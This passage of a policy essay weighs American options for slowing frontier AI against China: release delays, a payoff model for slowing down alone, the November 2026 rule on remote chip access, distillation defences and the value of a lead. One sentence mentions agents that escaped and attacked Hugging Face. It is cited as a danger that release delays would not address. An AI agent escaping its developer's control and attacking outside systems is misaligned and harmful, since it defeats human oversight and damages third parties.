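- A permanent ceiling would cost more than a single cut. If it stopped American progress altogether and China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months.
- Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cut would also slow improvements in software. However, companies would probably drop their least useful experiments first.
- Companies could move chips from serving customers to training, unless the rule covered both.
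- China's pace might fall as well, because its developers would have less new American work to follow.

A restriction on automated research could set a country back by much more than five months. If such research is the main reason for this year's faster progress, as Amodei thinks, a rule against it would remove much of that speed. That slowdown would make the rule useful for safety but also risky for one country to adopt alone.

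### Delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building new models but test them for longer before release. If China gains about six months by following the United States, an extra six-month delay would deny it about six months of new models to learn from. The real gap would stay about the same and might widen. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because American capabilities would grow as fast as before.

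A release delay would therefore help with only some of the dangers. It would give testers more time to prevent customers from misusing a model, and banks and hospitals more time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. But it would do little about accidents inside a company, such as the escape of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The model would also be a more valuable target for spies during the delay.

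The delay could also look like a Chinese advance. Epoch dates models by public release, so if American companies held back their models for six more months, the measured gap could fall from seven months towards one even though nothing had changed inside the laboratories. A politician who thinks every month of the lead matters would probably take this as a reason to end the policy.

American companies would lose some sales. ChinaTalk argues that those sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, which have far less compute to serve customers. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

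### When slowing down alone is worthwhile

In the two-state model, a state whose rival races always does better by racing too. But the model assumes that any racing brings the full danger D. Suppose instead that a slowdown by the leader alone removes a share r of the danger. It is then worthwhile if

rD > (l + kg) / (1 − k).

With the earlier values of g = 2 and l = 4, the right side is 10 when k = 0.5. If D is also 10, a slowdown that removed all the danger would only break even. If China's dependence on American work halves both g and l, the slowdown only has to remove more than half the danger to come out ahead.

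It is unclear how much danger an American slowdown would remove. New dangers appear first at the frontier, where all the leading developers are American, so slower progress there would delay them everywhere for a while. Chinese developers could still reach the same capabilities later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The case for slowing down alone is therefore stronger if a year or two of extra research would make later models much safer, as Amodei believes.

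### Export controls as a source of time

Amodei would slow down only as much as the American lead allows, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. His November essay supports coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the largest loophole was that the rules did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in foreign data centres. Southeast Asian countries soon became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips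 another fifth.

The November 2026 rule targets rented compute. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if it will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds used in the previous section, 750 chips could match the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but would need about seven years to match Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5.

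National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its rules.

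The rule already appears to be slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Tencent's president also expects slower training. These companies have an interest in telling investors that American policy caused their delays, but the estimates for Zhipu and Moonshot came from anonymous sources, not company announcements.

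The loss to China as a whole may be smaller. The same arithmetic that implies a slowdown would set the United States back only a little also limits what controls can achieve. If China lost a quarter of its compute, it would fall a little over one month behind on IFP's figures, or about two months if compute grows fivefold a year. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to 3 to 4.5 months. This would usefully extend a seven-month lead, but it is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

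China can also concentrate its remaining chips on the most important models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hold back an entire ecosystem more than any single training run. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of chips, and middlemen may find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* adds that if AI advances very fast, policies on building chip factories will come too late to matter.

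Stopping distillation might add more time than the new chip rule. Anthropic says its early measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99% and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. But it expects attackers to find ways around them. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still need to see the code the model writes and the tools it uses, and Chinese developers can train on those.

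### Containment or bargaining?

Tighter controls also give China a reason to see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain it. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, described the slowdown as a story that protects investors. Both comments come from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its officials believe.

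A more specific complaint, made in a commentary from Fudan University, concerns the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to support safety research, and its members now also use it to share information about Chinese distillation of their models. The companies can reasonably argue that copied models may lack safeguards. But a Chinese official asked to join a safety project with the same companies would have reason to wonder whether it had other purposes.

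China's actions are stronger evidence. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington had approved for sale, to push its companies towards domestic chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. China would have less reason to accept worse chips if it expected reliable access to American ones.

Controls could therefore give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they could also make a joint limit harder to reach, because a longer US lead makes China less likely to accept a freeze that preserves it.

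Some people hope that controls will instead persuade China to negotiate. Anthropic argues that a larger lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. The United States could also offer to relax the November rule in exchange for concessions, since officials can grant licences case by case. For example, they could allow more remote computing for companies that accept inspections, and withdraw it if inspectors found a violation. If remote access is worth only one or two months of progress, the United States would give up fairly little by allowing it.

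But a control is useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to lift it, and Amodei wants to keep the controls in place. Their bargaining value will also fall as Chinese chips improve. Analysts quoted by Lin expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the gap by 2027, so the United States may get the best terms early, when its officials are most reluctant to make concessions.

### What does a lead secure?

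Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China comes more from psychology than from what Chinese models can do. People who concede that Chinese models are behind often point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does little for its models while it lacks advanced chips. If every American lead looks too small, officials can always postpone a slowdown until they have a larger one.

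Others doubt that the country with the best model will necessarily win the competition. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier models and China as increasingly betting on deployment. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that China could do well with models a year or two behind if it put them into robots, factories and weapons faster. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier might do the United States little harm. But someone worried about China could conclude instead that the United States must not risk its lead in models because it may lose on deployment.

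A lead also offers limited protection from the technology itself. 80,000 Hours expects the dangers of the most powerful American models to reappear in Chinese ones about six months later. On that view, the lead mainly gives governments and companies warning, and its value depends on whether they use the time to fix weaknesses and improve safeguards.

Officials could answer Qian's question by naming in advance the lead, such as nine months, beyond which American developers would slow down. But a two-point difference on Epoch's index moved one estimate of the lead from five months to eight, so any official who wanted to keep racing could find a measure on which the lead was still too small.
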